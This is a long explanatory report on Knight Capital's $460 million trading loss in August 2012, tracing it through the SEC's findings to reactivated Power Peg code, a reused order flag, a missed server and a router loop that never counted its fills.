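# Knight Capital's 2012 Trading Loss and the Order Router That Did Not Track Its Own Positions

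## Knight Capital, its order router and the sources for what happened

On 1 August 2012 the US stockbroking firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million through a fault in its own trading software. A botched installation had reactivated long-disused code in SMARS, the automated router that sent many of the firm's orders to the stock exchanges. In the 45 minutes after the market opened, SMARS turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades and left Knight with about $6.65 billion of unwanted stock positions. These figures come from the *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013), published by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of US securities markets.

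### Knight's business

A broker buys and sells securities for other people, while a dealer trades on its own account. Under SEC guidance, a person who executes transactions for others on an exchange is clearly a broker, and a firm that advertises that it makes a market is clearly a dealer. Many firms do both and are called broker-dealers. NYSE's *Market Makers in Financial Markets* cites the SEC's definition of a market maker as a firm that publishes prices for a stock and is prepared to buy or sell at those prices. Because of such firms, an investor who wants to sell does not have to wait for another investor who wants the same shares.

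Knight opened in 1995 and had its headquarters in Jersey City, New Jersey. Knight Capital's *Form 10-K*, the annual report for 2012, explains that the firm did most of its market making as principal, which means that it traded with its own capital and earned the difference between the prices at which it bought and sold shares. Knight was therefore used to owning a lot of stock, at least briefly. When its systems bought shares that no customer had asked for, Knight owned those shares too and bore any loss on them.

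Six weeks before the failure, Knight's chief executive, Thomas M. Joyce, told a committee of Congress that the firm typically made about 4 million trades a day, worth over $24 billion, and dealt in some 19,000 securities (Joyce, 2012, *Testimony of Mr. Thomas M. Joyce*). Most of the trades were for retail (individual) investors who reached Knight through brokers such as Fidelity, Vanguard or TD Ameritrade. On 1 August, one faulty component made about as many trades in 45 minutes as the whole firm typically made in a day.

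According to the SEC, Knight's trading for itself and its customers made up about 10% of all trading in listed US shares throughout 2011 and 2012, and SMARS alone generally accounted for about 1% or more. *Knight Capital Says Trading Glitch Cost It $440 Million* (Popper, 2012), in the New York Times, put Knight's share of US stock trading at 11% between January and May 2012, citing the data company Tabb Group.

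At the end of June 2012, the firm had equity (assets minus debts) of about $1.5 billion and cash of $365 million, according to Knight Capital's quarterly report, *Form 10-Q* (2012). On an average day it traded about sixteen times its equity. A market maker can operate at that ratio because its purchases and sales largely offset one another, so it seldom has to hold more than a small part of the day's volume. This depends on the trades offsetting and on a person or system tracking the position that remains.

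### From the customer to the exchange

In an example Joyce gave Congress, an investor tells a broker to buy 500 shares of Starbucks, and the broker passes the order to Knight. Such an order first went through several other systems at Knight. The SEC lists a customer interface, an internal order management system and a system that could execute the order internally, with Knight as the other party to the trade. All of these contained checks against erroneous orders. An order that had to go to an outside market then went to the router, SMARS.

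The order as SMARS received it is called the parent order. One exchange may not have 500 shares on offer at a good price, so the router could divide the parent order into smaller child orders and send them to different places. Each completed trade is called an execution, or fill. Suppose the router sends a child order for 300 shares to one exchange and one for 200 to another. The first exchange fills its order completely, but the second has only 120 shares to sell. Knight has now bought 420 shares, so the router should send one more child order for the remaining 80. Once that is filled, the parent order is complete and the router should send nothing more.

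Orders and executions are easy to confuse in accounts of the event. A child order can produce one execution, several partial ones or none, so the number of child orders can differ from the number of executions. The 212 orders of 1 August were parent orders, and the 4 million trades were executions of child orders. Nobody has published an exact number of child orders; the SEC reported only that there were millions.

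### Prices, positions and checks

The bid is the highest price anyone is currently offering to pay for a stock, and the ask (or offer) is the lowest price at which anyone is offering to sell it. With a bid of $10.00 and an ask of $10.02, an investor who sells immediately receives $10.00 and an investor who buys immediately pays $10.02. A market maker on the other side of both trades keeps the two-cent difference.

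A trader who owns a stock has a long position in it, and one who has sold stock without owning it has a short position, according to the SEC's investor page *Stock Purchases and Sales*. A trader with a long position of 100 shares bought at $10 is down $100 if the price falls to $9. A trader with a short position, who borrowed 100 shares and sold them at $10, loses $100 if they have to buy them back at $11.

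A firm's net position is its long position minus its short position, so a firm that buys 300 shares of a stock and sells 100 is net long 200. Its gross position is the sum of the two, regardless of direction. Over a whole portfolio, with *q* shares of each stock (negative if short) at price *p*, the net value is the sum of *q* × *p*, and the gross value is the sum of |*q*| × *p*. At the end of the 45 minutes, Knight was net long about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks and net short about $3.15 billion in 74 others. Its net value was only about $350 million, while its gross value was about $6.65 billion. The gross value is the better guide to the danger because the two sides offset each other only when the stocks move together, and if the 80 stocks fall while the 74 rise, the firm loses on both.

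A pre-trade check examines an order before it leaves the firm. If the limit is 10,000 shares per order, the check blocks an order for 50,000. A post-trade check examines trades that have already happened. For example, a screen shows a risk manager that the firm now holds 50,000 shares, and the risk manager has to decide what to do. The difference may be slight when trading happens at human speed. But Knight's executions on 1 August averaged about 1,500 a second, so about 90,000 more took place during each minute a person spent working out what a screen meant.

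### State and feedback

Two ideas from computing, state and feedback, explain most of what follows. A program's state is the information it has stored at a given moment. For the Starbucks order, the state would include the number of shares ordered, 500, and the number filled so far, 420. Feedback is the information a program receives about the results of its own actions, such as an exchange's report that a child order has bought 120 shares.

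To stop, a router needs both the size of the parent order, *Q*, and the stored count of filled shares, *F*. In the simplest form, it sends child orders while *F* is less than *Q* and stops when they are equal. A careful router also subtracts child orders that are still awaiting an answer, so as not to order the same shares twice. For *F* to rise, the report of each execution has to reach the program, and the code has to add it to the count. If either step is missing, *F* stays at zero. The program then correctly computes from its stored numbers that 500 shares are still to be bought, sends an order, gets the same result again, and sends another.

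This rule does not use the firm's real holdings. A program can react only to its stored values and the inputs it receives, so a correct figure held elsewhere in the firm has no effect unless it is sent to the program. The SEC found that one part of Knight's order handling system had identified the parent orders as filled, but that this information was not sent to SMARS.

### What the record rests on

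The SEC's order of 16 October 2013 is the main source for almost every technical fact about the case. It gives specific dates, numbers of servers and the sequence of changes to the code. The order followed an inquiry of more than a year. According to Knight Capital's annual report, SEC examiners began work around 9 August 2012, and a formal investigation followed on 29 August.

The SEC's order is also a settlement. Knight consented to it "without admitting or denying the findings", so no court tested them. Knight did hold the records that could have contradicted the findings, and it still accepted their publication and a $12 million penalty, which makes the lack of a court test less of a weakness. A more practical limitation is that the SEC wrote the order to establish that Knight had broken rules, chiefly the one on controlling the risks of market access, and it gives the most detail where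 a control was missing. It does not explain, for example, the original purpose of Power Peg, the disused router function at the centre of the failure. The SEC's press release announcing the settlement is less precise than the order. The release refers to more than 4 million orders (SEC, 2013), while the SEC's order describes millions of orders and over 4 million executions.

Knight's filings are strongest on its finances and the nature of its business. Securities law makes a company answerable for false statements in them, and the annual report gives more accurate figures than the first estimate of the loss, about $440 million, which Knight Capital (2012) announced the day after the event. The filings are brief and guarded about causes. The quarterly report attributes the failure to software installed "that day", but the SEC says the installation proceeded in stages from 27 July. The annual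 report repeats the sentence without "that day". The quarterly report also says that Knight's regulated subsidiaries met their net capital requirements (the minimum of readily available funds that a broker must hold) "at all times", while the SEC mentions "significant net capital problems". Both statements can be true, since a firm can come close to the minimum without falling below it, and the SEC did not charge Knight with breaching the capital rules. But Knight was trying to win back its customers in August 2012, so it had good reason to choose the more reassuring description.

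Press reports from that month are useful for showing what people could see from outside the router. Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced (2012), in *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No ‘Off’ Switch*, drew on Knight employees, the New York Stock Exchange and their newspaper's own minute-by-minute analysis of trading volume, which has no equivalent in the SEC's order. Reporters depended on anonymous sources for the cause. Bloomberg News' *Knight Trading Loss Linked to Dormant Software* cited two people who were right that an installation had reactivated old software, well over a year before the SEC confirmed it. They also said that the software multiplied trades by one thousand, which does not fit the SEC's description of a router that kept sending orders with no fixed multiple. Their remark that staff searched "eight sets of software" may be a garbled reference to the eight servers that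 ran SMARS. IEEE Spectrum's *New Insights into Knight Capital Trading Snafu* picked up the Bloomberg story, noted how much it left unexplained, and concluded that readers would probably have to wait for the SEC.

*The Knight Capital Disaster* is a web article that draws on public sources and on people who worked at Knight at the time. Its author calls the account "second- or third-hand". It gives the most vivid description of the morning and the fullest history of the code, but it gets some checkable facts wrong. It puts the number of servers at ten, while the SEC puts it at eight, and the positions at $7.65 billion, while the SEC's two figures add up to $6.65 billion. It also presents handling retail orders as a new business for Knight in 2012, but the Knight Capital quarterly report shows $22 million in payments for order flow (fees to brokers for sending their customers' orders) in the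 second quarter of 2011.

The article's best-known detail is a deployment script that skipped any server it could not reach and still reported success. The SEC's order mentions no script, only a technician who did not copy the new code to one server. Both versions could be true, since a technician who runs a faulty script has also failed to copy the code, but the script remains unconfirmed. Later writers have treated it as established, though repeating it adds no evidence. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026) gives it as the cause without qualification. *Software is infrastructure* (2025) describes both a manual deployment and a silently failing script in the same sentence, and calls Power Peg a "test module", which is not in the SEC's order either. Other details found only in the web article, including its explanation of what Power Peg was for, may well be right, since former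 employees would know such things, but they are far less authoritative than the SEC's findings.

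## How unused code was put back into operation

Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers that ran SMARS. The code was still callable, so any order arriving with the Power Peg flag set to "yes" would start it. Knight later gave the flag a new meaning, and on 1 August 2012 it began sending orders with the flag set to "yes". One server still had only the old code, so those orders started Power Peg there.

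### Power Peg from 2003 to 2005

The SEC described only one part of Power Peg, the cumulative quantity function, which counted filled shares to determine when Power Peg should stop.

The web article *The Knight Capital Disaster* describes Power Peg as a tool for manual market making. A trader placed an order at a fixed price, and each time another firm traded against it, SMARS placed a new one at the same price. The trader cancelled the order when the market was about to move. If the trader did not, SMARS cancelled it once the number of filled shares became very large.

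Willis (2024), in an article adapted from his book *Deming's Journey to Profound Knowledge*, instead describes Power Peg as test software that bought high and sold low so that Knight could try out its trading algorithms in a controlled setting. He says he worked from second- and third-hand information. Neither version has official confirmation, but the market-making one fits the SEC's description better, since a function that keeps replacing filled orders needs a running count to finish.

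According to the web article, Knight retired Power Peg by marking the option as obsolete, moving its users to other order types and changing the default settings of the programs that sent orders so that they would not select it. Engineers left the code in SMARS because it was intertwined with other parts of the router and the tests still passed. If this is right, Knight's protection against Power Peg after 2003 depended entirely on the sending programs not setting its flag.

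In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the SMARS code. The SEC briefly explained in its later discussion of violations that Knight wanted to use the counter in another application. The engineer John Allspaw missed this explanation in *Counterfactual Thinking, Rules, and The Knight Capital Accident* (Kitchen Soap, 2013), where he objected that the SEC never gave a reason and that engineers seldom make such a change without one. The SEC did not say what the engineers expected to happen to Power Peg. The move disconnected Power Peg from the count, so it would keep sending child orders after a parent order was filled. Knight did not retest Power Peg afterward, and the SEC concluded that the firm had disabled the counter inadvertently.

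The web article says that tests for Power Peg began to fail during the 2005 work and that engineers deleted them because nobody used the function any more. It also identifies a different fault than the SEC does, in the code that reported Power Peg's positions back to the trading programs. Both faults could have existed, but only the one the SEC identified directly explains why the router did not stop. The deleted tests matter more than this discrepancy because, if they existed, Knight had a warning that Power Peg was broken and dismissed it as irrelevant. In that case, a rule requiring a retest would have helped only if someone had acted on the result.

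### The reused flag

In 2012 Knight needed a way to mark orders for the Retail Liquidity Program (RLP), through which the New York Stock Exchange offered individual investors better prices. The SEC approved the program on 3 July as a 12-month pilot, and it was due to open on 1 August. Willis says Knight's chief executive hesitated for a year and then left the developers only 30 days. He wrongly dates the approval to June, but there were only 29 days between the approval and the opening. The SEC did not say when Knight began writing its code, so it is unclear how far haste contributed to the loss.

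Knight marked the new orders with the old Power Peg flag. The SEC confirmed the reuse but did not explain it. According to *The Knight Capital Disaster*, orders travelled to SMARS as compact binary records, in which each yes/no option used one bit of a fixed-size field. Every bit was already assigned, so an engineer took one from an option that nobody used. Enlarging the field would presumably have meant changing every program that wrote or read those records.

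The new version of SMARS would replace the Power Peg code with RLP code, and a "yes" in the flag would then start the RLP function. If a customer's order for 500 shares reaches SMARS with the flag set to "yes", the result depends on which server handles it.

| | Updated server | Missed server |
|---|---|---|
| Code that reads the flag | New RLP code | Old Power Peg code |
| What "yes" starts | RLP function | Power Peg |
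| After 500 shares are filled | Stops sending child orders | Keeps sending child orders |

Because Knight reused Power Peg's old flag, the old code on the missed server treated an order carrying that flag as a valid instruction to run Power Peg. If Knight had used a new flag, the old code would have contained no instruction for it. The server would have either rejected the order or handled it as an ordinary one, depending on how SMARS treated flags it did not recognise. Some customers might have missed a slightly better price, and Knight would have had a small fault to trace.

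Since 2003, Knight had been protected because its programs did not set the flag. Reusing the flag ended that protection, since from 1 August the programs had to set it for every RLP order. The plan was safe only if every server had the new code before the first flagged order arrived and none went back to the old code while flagged orders were still coming in.

### The missed server

Knight began installing the new code on Friday 27 July. According to the SEC, it added the code to a few servers at a time on successive days. One of its technicians did not copy the code to one of the eight servers. No second technician reviewed the work, and nobody at Knight noticed the omission. Other groups at the firm had written procedures for developing and deploying code, but there were none for SMARS.

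Firms install software in stages so that a fault in a new version affects only some of their machines at first. Old and new versions therefore run at the same time during the rollout. During Knight's rollout, a server with old code could simply have been scheduled for a later stage. Old code indicated a mistake only if it was still there after the last stage, and someone had to check the servers to find it.

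*The Knight Capital Disaster* gives a different account of the installation. The official procedure was for an employee to log in to each machine, copy the new program to it and change its settings. The operations team worried that somebody would forget a machine, so one of its members wrote a script to update them all. Nobody tested or reviewed the script, because it was only a convenience. On 27 July, one of the ten machines was down for maintenance and refused the connection. The script skipped it without reporting a failure, and the machine later came back into service with the old version.

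The article describes one run of the script on 27 July followed by a three-day wait, which fits poorly with the SEC's account of a staged installation. A technician could have run a script once for each stage, but the article doesn't describe that.

Coverage from 2012 supports the outline of the SEC's account. That August, the Wall Street Journal, as quoted in Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012), cited sources who, like those of Bloomberg News, blamed an upgrade that activated an older system. They also linked the upgrade to the exchange's new program. INSEAD Knowledge stated that people had failed to install the new system on all of Knight's trading platforms. This matches the missed server, although the piece is commentary and carries less weight than the reporting.

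Knight's own explanation was less specific. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Big losses from trading glitch send Knight Capital shares plunging*, the firm blamed newly installed software for the erroneous orders and said it had removed the software. The installation did trigger the failure, but the SEC found that all seven updated servers had processed their orders correctly and that the trouble started with the old code on the eighth. In a 2 August television interview quoted by Bloomberg News, Joyce called the failure "an infrastructure problem" and ruled out the firm's quantitative trading tools as the cause. His description is consistent with a bad installation, but also with many other faults.

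None of these reports mentions the script, the maintenance, the deleted tests or the shortage of bits. All four rest on the web article.

Allspaw said the SEC had not explained what made the technician confident that all the servers had the new code. He suggested a dashboard, an alert or some other feedback from the deployment process. A false report of success from the script would explain that confidence well, but this doesn't prove that the script gave one. Whether it did affects the remedy. A checklist might have been enough if the technician simply forgot a server, but if the script's report was false, a colleague who checked only its final message would have been misled too.

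### Why the trial did not expose the fault

According to the web article, Knight ran the new version for three days before it switched on RLP trading, and saw no errors. It also sent a limited number of RLP orders through one of the live servers, and these worked. The SEC did not mention either precaution. If the article is right, Knight was more careful than the SEC's findings suggest, though the precautions did not prevent the loss.

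During the three days, no customer orders carried the flag, so the missed server processed ordinary orders correctly with the same code it had used before. Power Peg did not run, and there was no sign of a problem. Waiting a month under these conditions would not have revealed one either.

The trial with RLP orders used the flag, but only on a server that had the new code. It correctly showed that the RLP function worked, but could not show whether the other servers had it. Sending a flagged order to every server would have revealed the difference, although it would also have started Power Peg in the live market on the missed server. Comparing the program files on the eight servers would have been safer because it requires no orders.

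The first flagged customer orders reached SMARS before the market opened on 1 August and set off warning e-mails that nobody acted on.

### Which failure mattered most

Four days after the SEC published its findings, the finance professor Jayanth Varma ranked Knight's failures in *SEC order explains Knight Capital systems failure* on jrvarma.in. He thought the biggest came in 2005, when Knight changed the counter without running the full set of regression tests, which check that a change has not broken existing functions. In his view, a firm must test any code it leaves in a system, used or not. He also faulted the 2003 decision to leave Power Peg executable, and would have disabled it in the source code. He called the lack of a second check in 2012 "perhaps least egregious".

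The SEC's press release names two "critical technology missteps", the code change of 2005 and the faulty deployment of 2012, without ranking them. Varma suspected a legal reason for the SEC's emphasis. The Market Access Rule, which Knight had broken, dates from November 2010, after the two failures he considered biggest. He suggested that the SEC found it awkward to impose a $12 million penalty because a technician had not copied a file, and added a long list of other faults to justify it. Varma overlooks that Power Peg was still on the servers after the rule took effect. The SEC dated the violations from July 2011, and from then on Knight kept a dangerous function in a system with market access and had no procedure to prevent its activation. That the danger was older than the rule matters little for whether Knight broke it.

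One way to test the ranking is to change one link at a time and ask whether the losses would still have happened.

If Knight had deleted Power Peg in 2003, the flag could not have started it on any server. The server that missed the 2012 update would have mishandled some RLP orders, probably without serious harm.

If the SEC described the counter correctly, a working counter would still have let Power Peg start on 1 August but would have stopped it when each parent order was full. According to the web article, the counter stopped Power Peg only at a very large total, so even a working one might have let it trade far more shares than a small customer order called for.

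If Knight had used a new flag, Power Peg would have stayed dormant on the missed server, as it had for years. Varma mentions the reuse but leaves it off his list of failures. This is the main weakness of his ranking, because the reuse connected live customer orders to a function that had until then been broken but harmless. If there really were no spare bits, Knight could have removed Power Peg in one release, confirmed its removal on every server, and given the flag its new meaning in a later release. The same failure would then have happened only if one server had missed both installations.

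If the technician had updated all eight servers, or a colleague had caught the omission, 1 August would probably have passed without incident. But restoring the previous version while RLP orders were arriving would still have reactivated Power Peg, as Knight's staff discovered that morning when they removed the new code from the seven updated servers. Varma has a point, because a correct installation would have protected Knight only until somebody reversed it, while deleting Power Peg or repairing its counter would have protected it from later mistakes too.

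The SEC wrote that "a simple double-check" could have averted the event. Allspaw doubted that reviews guarantee safety, and cited the software safety researcher Nancy Leveson. She told an SEC round table in 2012 that when she led a review of the Space Shuttle's code in 1992, NASA was spending $100 million a year on it and there were still gaps of concern. But checking whether eight servers hold the same file is much easier than finding every flaw in the Shuttle's software, so the SEC's claim is reasonable if the second person looks at the servers themselves.

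Changing any one of these links would probably have prevented the loss on 1 August, so the test alone cannot rank them. Varma's ranking is largely about blame, which depends on what people could have known at the time. Allspaw's wider complaint in Kitchen Soap is that statements about what Knight should have done do not explain why its employees thought their actions sensible, and that a loss of $460 million makes every earlier decision look worse than a loss of $1,000 would have. Keeping Power Peg had no reported cost to Knight for nine years. According to *The Knight Capital Disaster*, some other trading firms quietly admitted afterwards that they had followed similar practices and been lucky.

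## Why the router kept sending orders that were already filled

Once a flagged order had started Power Peg on the missed server, the only internal check that could have stopped it was the cumulative quantity function, which Knight had disconnected in 2005. The SEC's press release describes the resulting router as "unable to recognize when orders had been filled".

### The loop and its missing count

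Knight has never published the code, so this reconstruction is based on the SEC's description. *Q* is the number of shares in the parent order, and *C* is the running count of filled shares (called *F* in the Starbucks example).

```
C = 0
while C < Q:
    send a child order for up to 100 shares
    wait for the exchange's report
    C = C + shares filled
stop
```

The real program must have been more complicated, because a router can have several child orders in the market at once and has to handle partial fills and cancellations. The SEC wrote that child orders left the server "in rapid sequence", which may mean that Power Peg did not wait for a report on one order before sending the next.

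On 1 August the loop ran without the line that updates *C*:

```
C = 0
while C < Q:
    send a child order for up to 100 shares
    wait for the exchange's report
stop
```

Nothing in the loop now changes *C* or *Q*, so the test has the same result on every pass and the program never reaches the last line. Programmers often prove that a loop will end by finding a whole number that falls on each pass and cannot drop below zero. Here that number is *Q* − *C*, the shares still to be traded. If every pass fills at least one share, a 500-share order takes at most 500 passes. Without the update, *Q* − *C* stays at 500 however long the loop runs.

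Other versions of the fault fit the SEC's wording equally well. The counter now ran earlier in the SMARS code, so it may have set *C* only once, before any child order went out. It may have kept a correct count somewhere that Power Peg no longer read. Or Knight may have moved the stopping test out of Power Peg along with the counter, since the same function counted the shares and signalled Power Peg to stop. The orders reaching the market would have looked the same in each case.

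Endless loops are a common bug, and most do far less damage than Knight's. *Software is infrastructure* prints a model of the loop that froze Microsoft's 30 GB Zune music players on 31 December 2008. The loop converted a number of days into a year by repeatedly subtracting 365 days, or 366 for a leap year, as long as more than 365 remained. On the last day of a leap year, exactly 366 remained, which kept the loop running, but the leap-year branch subtracted only when more than 366 remained, so the number never changed. The Zune simply stopped responding, whereas Knight's router kept working at full speed, and each pass of its loop could buy or sell shares with Knight's money.

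### A 500-share order

Suppose a customer wants to buy 500 shares and each child order immediately buys 100. With the counter, the router stops after five fills.

| Fill | Shares bought so far | *C* with the counter | Next step | *C* without the counter | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | Send another | 0 | Send another |
| 4 | 400 | 400 | Send another | 0 | Send another |
| 5 | 500 | 500 | Stop | 0 | Send another |
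| 6 | 600 | – | – | 0 | Send another |
| 100 | 10,000 | – | – | 0 | Send another |

The two versions trade identically through the fifth fill, and both give the customer the right number of shares. From the sixth fill on, the faulty version trades shares for Knight's own account. A test that checked only whether Power Peg could fill an order would therefore have passed. To find the fault, the tester had to watch what the program did after the order was filled.

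The exchanges' reports could not replace the missing count. Brokers and exchanges commonly use a standard message format called FIX. FIX Protocol Limited defines its CumQty field as the total quantity filled. *Execution Report Message Fields*, a specification from the exchange operator Cboe, also includes LeavesQty, which for a live order is its size minus CumQty. These fields correspond to *C* and *Q* − *C* in the pseudocode, but the exchange calculates them for the child order it received. After the sixth fill in the example, the report would correctly show 100 shares executed and none left, just as it did after the first. The exchange had no reason to connect the six child orders, so only Knight could add them up.

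### What Power Peg was for

If *The Knight Capital Disaster* is right that Power Peg was a tool for manual market making, repeated sending was part of the design. An ordinary routing function counts each fill toward completing the order, but Power Peg responded to a fill by placing the same order again. The web article says this "pegged" the stock to a price, which would explain the name.

The SEC's order confirms only the parts of this account about the repeated child orders and the running count. It does not mention market makers, fixed prices or cancellation by a trader.

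The two sources give different stopping points for the router, one at a filled parent order and the other at a very large total. These could be the same rule if market makers entered that total as the size of the parent order. In that case, a working counter would have stopped a customer's 500-share order at 500 shares.

The fixed price makes the size of the price moves harder to explain. The SEC found that Knight's executions contributed to moves of more than 5% in 75 stocks, but a buy order that keeps reappearing at $10.00 does not push a stock above $10.00, and it goes unfilled if the market rises. The explanation may be the type of customer order. According to the SEC, the 212 parent orders were meant for the opening auction, in which an exchange sets a stock's first price of the day. If many of them were market orders, which accept whatever price is available, Power Peg had no fixed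 price to return to, and each new child order could trade at a worse price than the last. This is only a possible explanation, because the SEC did not say what type of orders they were.

### The averages behind 4 million trades

According to the SEC, the loop traded more than 397 million shares in 45 minutes, an average of roughly 147,000 per second.

| Average | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
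| Executions per second | 4,000,000 ÷ 2,700 | about 1,480 |
| Shares per execution | 397,000,000 ÷ 4,000,000 | about 99 |
| Executions per parent order | 4,000,000 ÷ 212 | about 19,000 |
| Executions per second for each parent order | 1,480 ÷ 212 | about 7 |
| Shares per parent order | 397,000,000 ÷ 212 | about 1.9 million |

Seven executions a second for each parent order is slow for a trading program. Even a router that sent one child order at a time and waited a seventh of a second for each reply could reach that rate. The total became so large because about two hundred parent orders each started their own loop, and none of the loops ended.

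The average of 99 shares is close to 100, the usual trading unit for US stocks, so many of the child orders may have been for 100 shares. A mix of larger and smaller trades could also produce that average.

Trading rates could differ a lot from stock to stock. Spread evenly over 154 stocks, 1,480 executions a second comes to fewer than ten per stock. International Business Times reported that an analysis by the market technology firm Nanex showed 39 to 40 trades a second in shares of Exelon, about four times that average. Nanex read this rate from a chart of very short intervals, so it may not have lasted the whole 45 minutes.

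The rate for each parent order is probably too low, because some loops started late, after Knight's staff removed the new code from the seven updated servers. An order that arrived halfway through would have needed 14 executions a second to reach 19,000 by the end. The SEC's order is not quite consistent about when the parent orders arrived. In it, the SEC describes the 212 as orders received before the market opened, but also says that removing the new code caused "additional incoming parent orders" to start Power Peg. Perhaps the first description applies only to most of the 212. Without a published breakdown by server and minute, outsiders cannot tell how many loops were running at any given time.

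These averages also make the claim by Bloomberg News' two sources that the old software multiplied trades by one thousand more understandable. Knight traded about 1.9 million shares per parent order, which would be a thousand times the intended amount if the average customer order was 1,900 shares, and about 3,700 times if it was 500. The sources may have known the rough scale of the result, and either they or Bloomberg may have described it as the way the software worked.

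### The correct count elsewhere in Knight

The SEC found that another part of Knight's order handling system had identified the parent orders as filled but did not pass this information to SMARS. Execution reports were therefore reaching the firm, and at least one program was processing them correctly. Knight's systems also matched executions against the unfilled quantity of each parent order and put those that did not match into the 33 Account. This matching required a figure equivalent to *Q* − *C*, which Power Peg lacked and which should have stopped its loop.

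*Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* attributes the unintended orders to "desynchronization between order initiation and completion recording". The phrase correctly separates sending orders from recording their completion, but it could also describe a record that ran a few seconds behind the orders. Such a delay would have corrected itself, whereas Power Peg never received a count of what had been filled, even a late one.

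Within days of the loss, George Michaels, the head of a tax software firm and a former technologist at Morgan Stanley and Goldman Sachs, guessed the fault. He said in WatersTechnology's *What Went Wrong at Knight?* that the algorithm had probably failed to register its fills and kept trading when it should have shut off. He compared it to the enchanted broom in Disney's *Fantasia*, which keeps emptying buckets of water until the place floods, though Power Peg, unlike the broom, had a way to stop until 2005. His guess suggests that an experienced engineer could recognise this kind of failure from the trading alone. It is not independent evidence for the SEC's finding, because he had no inside information and other people quoted at the time guessed differently.

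Sending SMARS the correct count would have helped only if Power Peg had code to act on it. *The Knight Capital Disaster* says traders used to cancel Power Peg orders themselves. If the cancel command still worked in 2012, the system that identified parent orders as filled could in principle have used it, and Knight would have needed only to connect that system to the command.

The other fault described in the same article, incorrect reporting of positions back to the trading programs, may have made the problem harder to find. The programs' risk checks relied on these incorrect positions, so the programs kept sending orders as usual. According to the article, Knight could have shut down the right programs if the positions had been correct.

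### What the router could act on

The record allows a partial inventory of the information Power Peg had when it sent a child order.

| Information | Available to Power Peg? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Stock, and whether to buy or sell | Yes | It could not have created child orders otherwise |
| Size of the parent order | Probably | The original counter needed it to determine when to stop |
| Limit on the price | Not from Knight's price cap | The SEC says the cap did not cover these orders |
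| Shares already filled | No | The SEC says it sent orders regardless of executions |
| Knight's position in the stock or overall | No sign of it | The SEC describes no automatic check in SMARS |
| Knight's capital | No sign of it | *The Knight Capital Disaster* says SMARS executed orders regardless of capital |
| Profit or loss | No sign of it | The SEC mentions automatic shutdowns on this basis only for certain strategies of one trading group |

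The last three rows are less certain than the fourth because the SEC examined Knight's controls and did not list everything SMARS stored. SMARS may have held some of these figures in memory or logs without their affecting its orders. The missing fill count was specific to Power Peg. The seven updated servers processed their orders correctly, so the RLP code must have had some working way to finish an order.

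SMARS did have one safeguard of its own, the price cap. When a parent order arrived, the cap kept the order's limit price within 9.5% of the best price available. If the lowest offer was $10.00, the router could pay at most $10.95. The cap did not apply to orders that Knight received before the opening and intended for the opening auction, which the SEC says included the 212 orders. Even if it had applied, it would have limited the price of each trade but not the number of trades, so Power Peg could have kept buying at $10.50 indefinitely. The cap might have interrupted trading in the 37 stocks that moved by more than 10%, but most of the 154 stocks moved less.

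### One order and the whole firm

The router had neither a count of the shares filled for each parent order nor information about the whole firm's position, capital and losses. Power Peg had the count until 2005, when Knight disconnected it by mistake. The SEC's order describes no automatic check in SMARS, at any time, on the firm's position, capital or losses. According to *The Knight Capital Disaster*, nobody at Knight had built anything to manage the financial risk from a malfunctioning order-sending server.

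A firm needs both a count of the shares filled on each order and a limit on its total position. Suppose a customer's faulty computer sends the same 500-share order 10,000 times. A router with a perfect count fills each order exactly and still trades 5 million shares that nobody wanted. Only a check on the total would catch this. With a count, Power Peg would have stopped once it had filled a 500-share parent order. A firm-wide limit would also have stopped it, without any information about parent orders, but only after the unwanted position had grown to the limit.

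The SEC suggested a check between these two levels that would compare the orders leaving SMARS with those that entered it. In the worked example, 500 shares come in, so executions for 600 would reveal a fault, but only after one excess fill. This comparison can be made without knowing the firm's capital. It would have to run outside Power Peg, because a check that used Power Peg's counter would have failed with it.

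Knight's other systems had checked the parent orders, and there was nothing wrong with them. But those checks could not have examined the millions of child orders that SMARS had yet to create. Varma thought the SEC's demand for controls inside SMARS unreasonable. He argued on jrvarma.in that code which only other code calls would not normally repeat earlier checks, just as a banking program does not ask for the customer's password again in every routine. This is a fair point about the parent orders, but in his comparison SMARS would be a routine that receives permission for one payment and makes thousands. Something has to check those payments against the permission, even if the routine does not need the password again.

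In Kitchen Soap, Allspaw called the counter a guardrail meant to fail "closed", or halt the process under set conditions. But it could stop the router only while it received updates, and without them the router sent more orders. A count of shares sent, updated in the same step that sends them, would fail more safely. A router with a 500-share order could send child orders totaling 500 shares, then send more only after an exchange confirmed that some shares had gone unfilled. If the program failed to process the exchange's reports, it would stop too early, and the customer might receive 300 shares instead of 500.

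## How the positions grew and became a loss

Every fill beyond a customer's order added to Knight's own position. According to the SEC, the 397 million shares traded in 154 stocks left the firm net long about $3.5 billion in 80 of them and net short about $3.15 billion in the other 74. The positions averaged about $43 million per stock, and their gross total was more than four times Knight's equity and 18 times its cash.

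Knight had to pay for the shares it had bought and deliver the shares it had sold short. A US broker that sells short must mark the order as a short sale and must first borrow the stock or have reasonable grounds to believe that it can. The SEC found that Knight marked its short sales as "long" and had neither borrowed the stock nor had reasonable grounds to believe that it could.

In 75 of the stocks, Knight's executions made up more than 20% of the trading volume and contributed to price moves of more than 5%. In 37 of those, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for over half the volume. Wizzard Software, for example, closed at $3.50 the night before and then rose above $14 (Wagner, 2012, *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss*).

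### A paper gain before the loss

At any moment, sellers offer only a limited number of shares at the best price. A program that keeps buying uses these up and has to pay the next, slightly higher price. When the buying stops, the price tends to fall back because no news about the company supports it. The buyer then has to sell the shares, which uses up the best bids and pushes the price down further.

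Suppose a stock trades at $10.00 and a faulty program buys 50,000 shares in five lots of 10,000. Each lot raises the price of the next by 10 cents. For simplicity, the example ignores the gap between bid and ask.

| Step | Latest price | Shares held | Total paid | Value at latest price | Gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lot | $10.00 | 10,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $0 |
| Third lot | $10.20 | 30,000 | $303,000 | $306,000 | +$3,000 |
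| Fifth lot | $10.40 | 50,000 | $510,000 | $520,000 | +$10,000 |
| Buying stops and the price falls back | $10.00 | 50,000 | $510,000 | $500,000 | −$10,000 |
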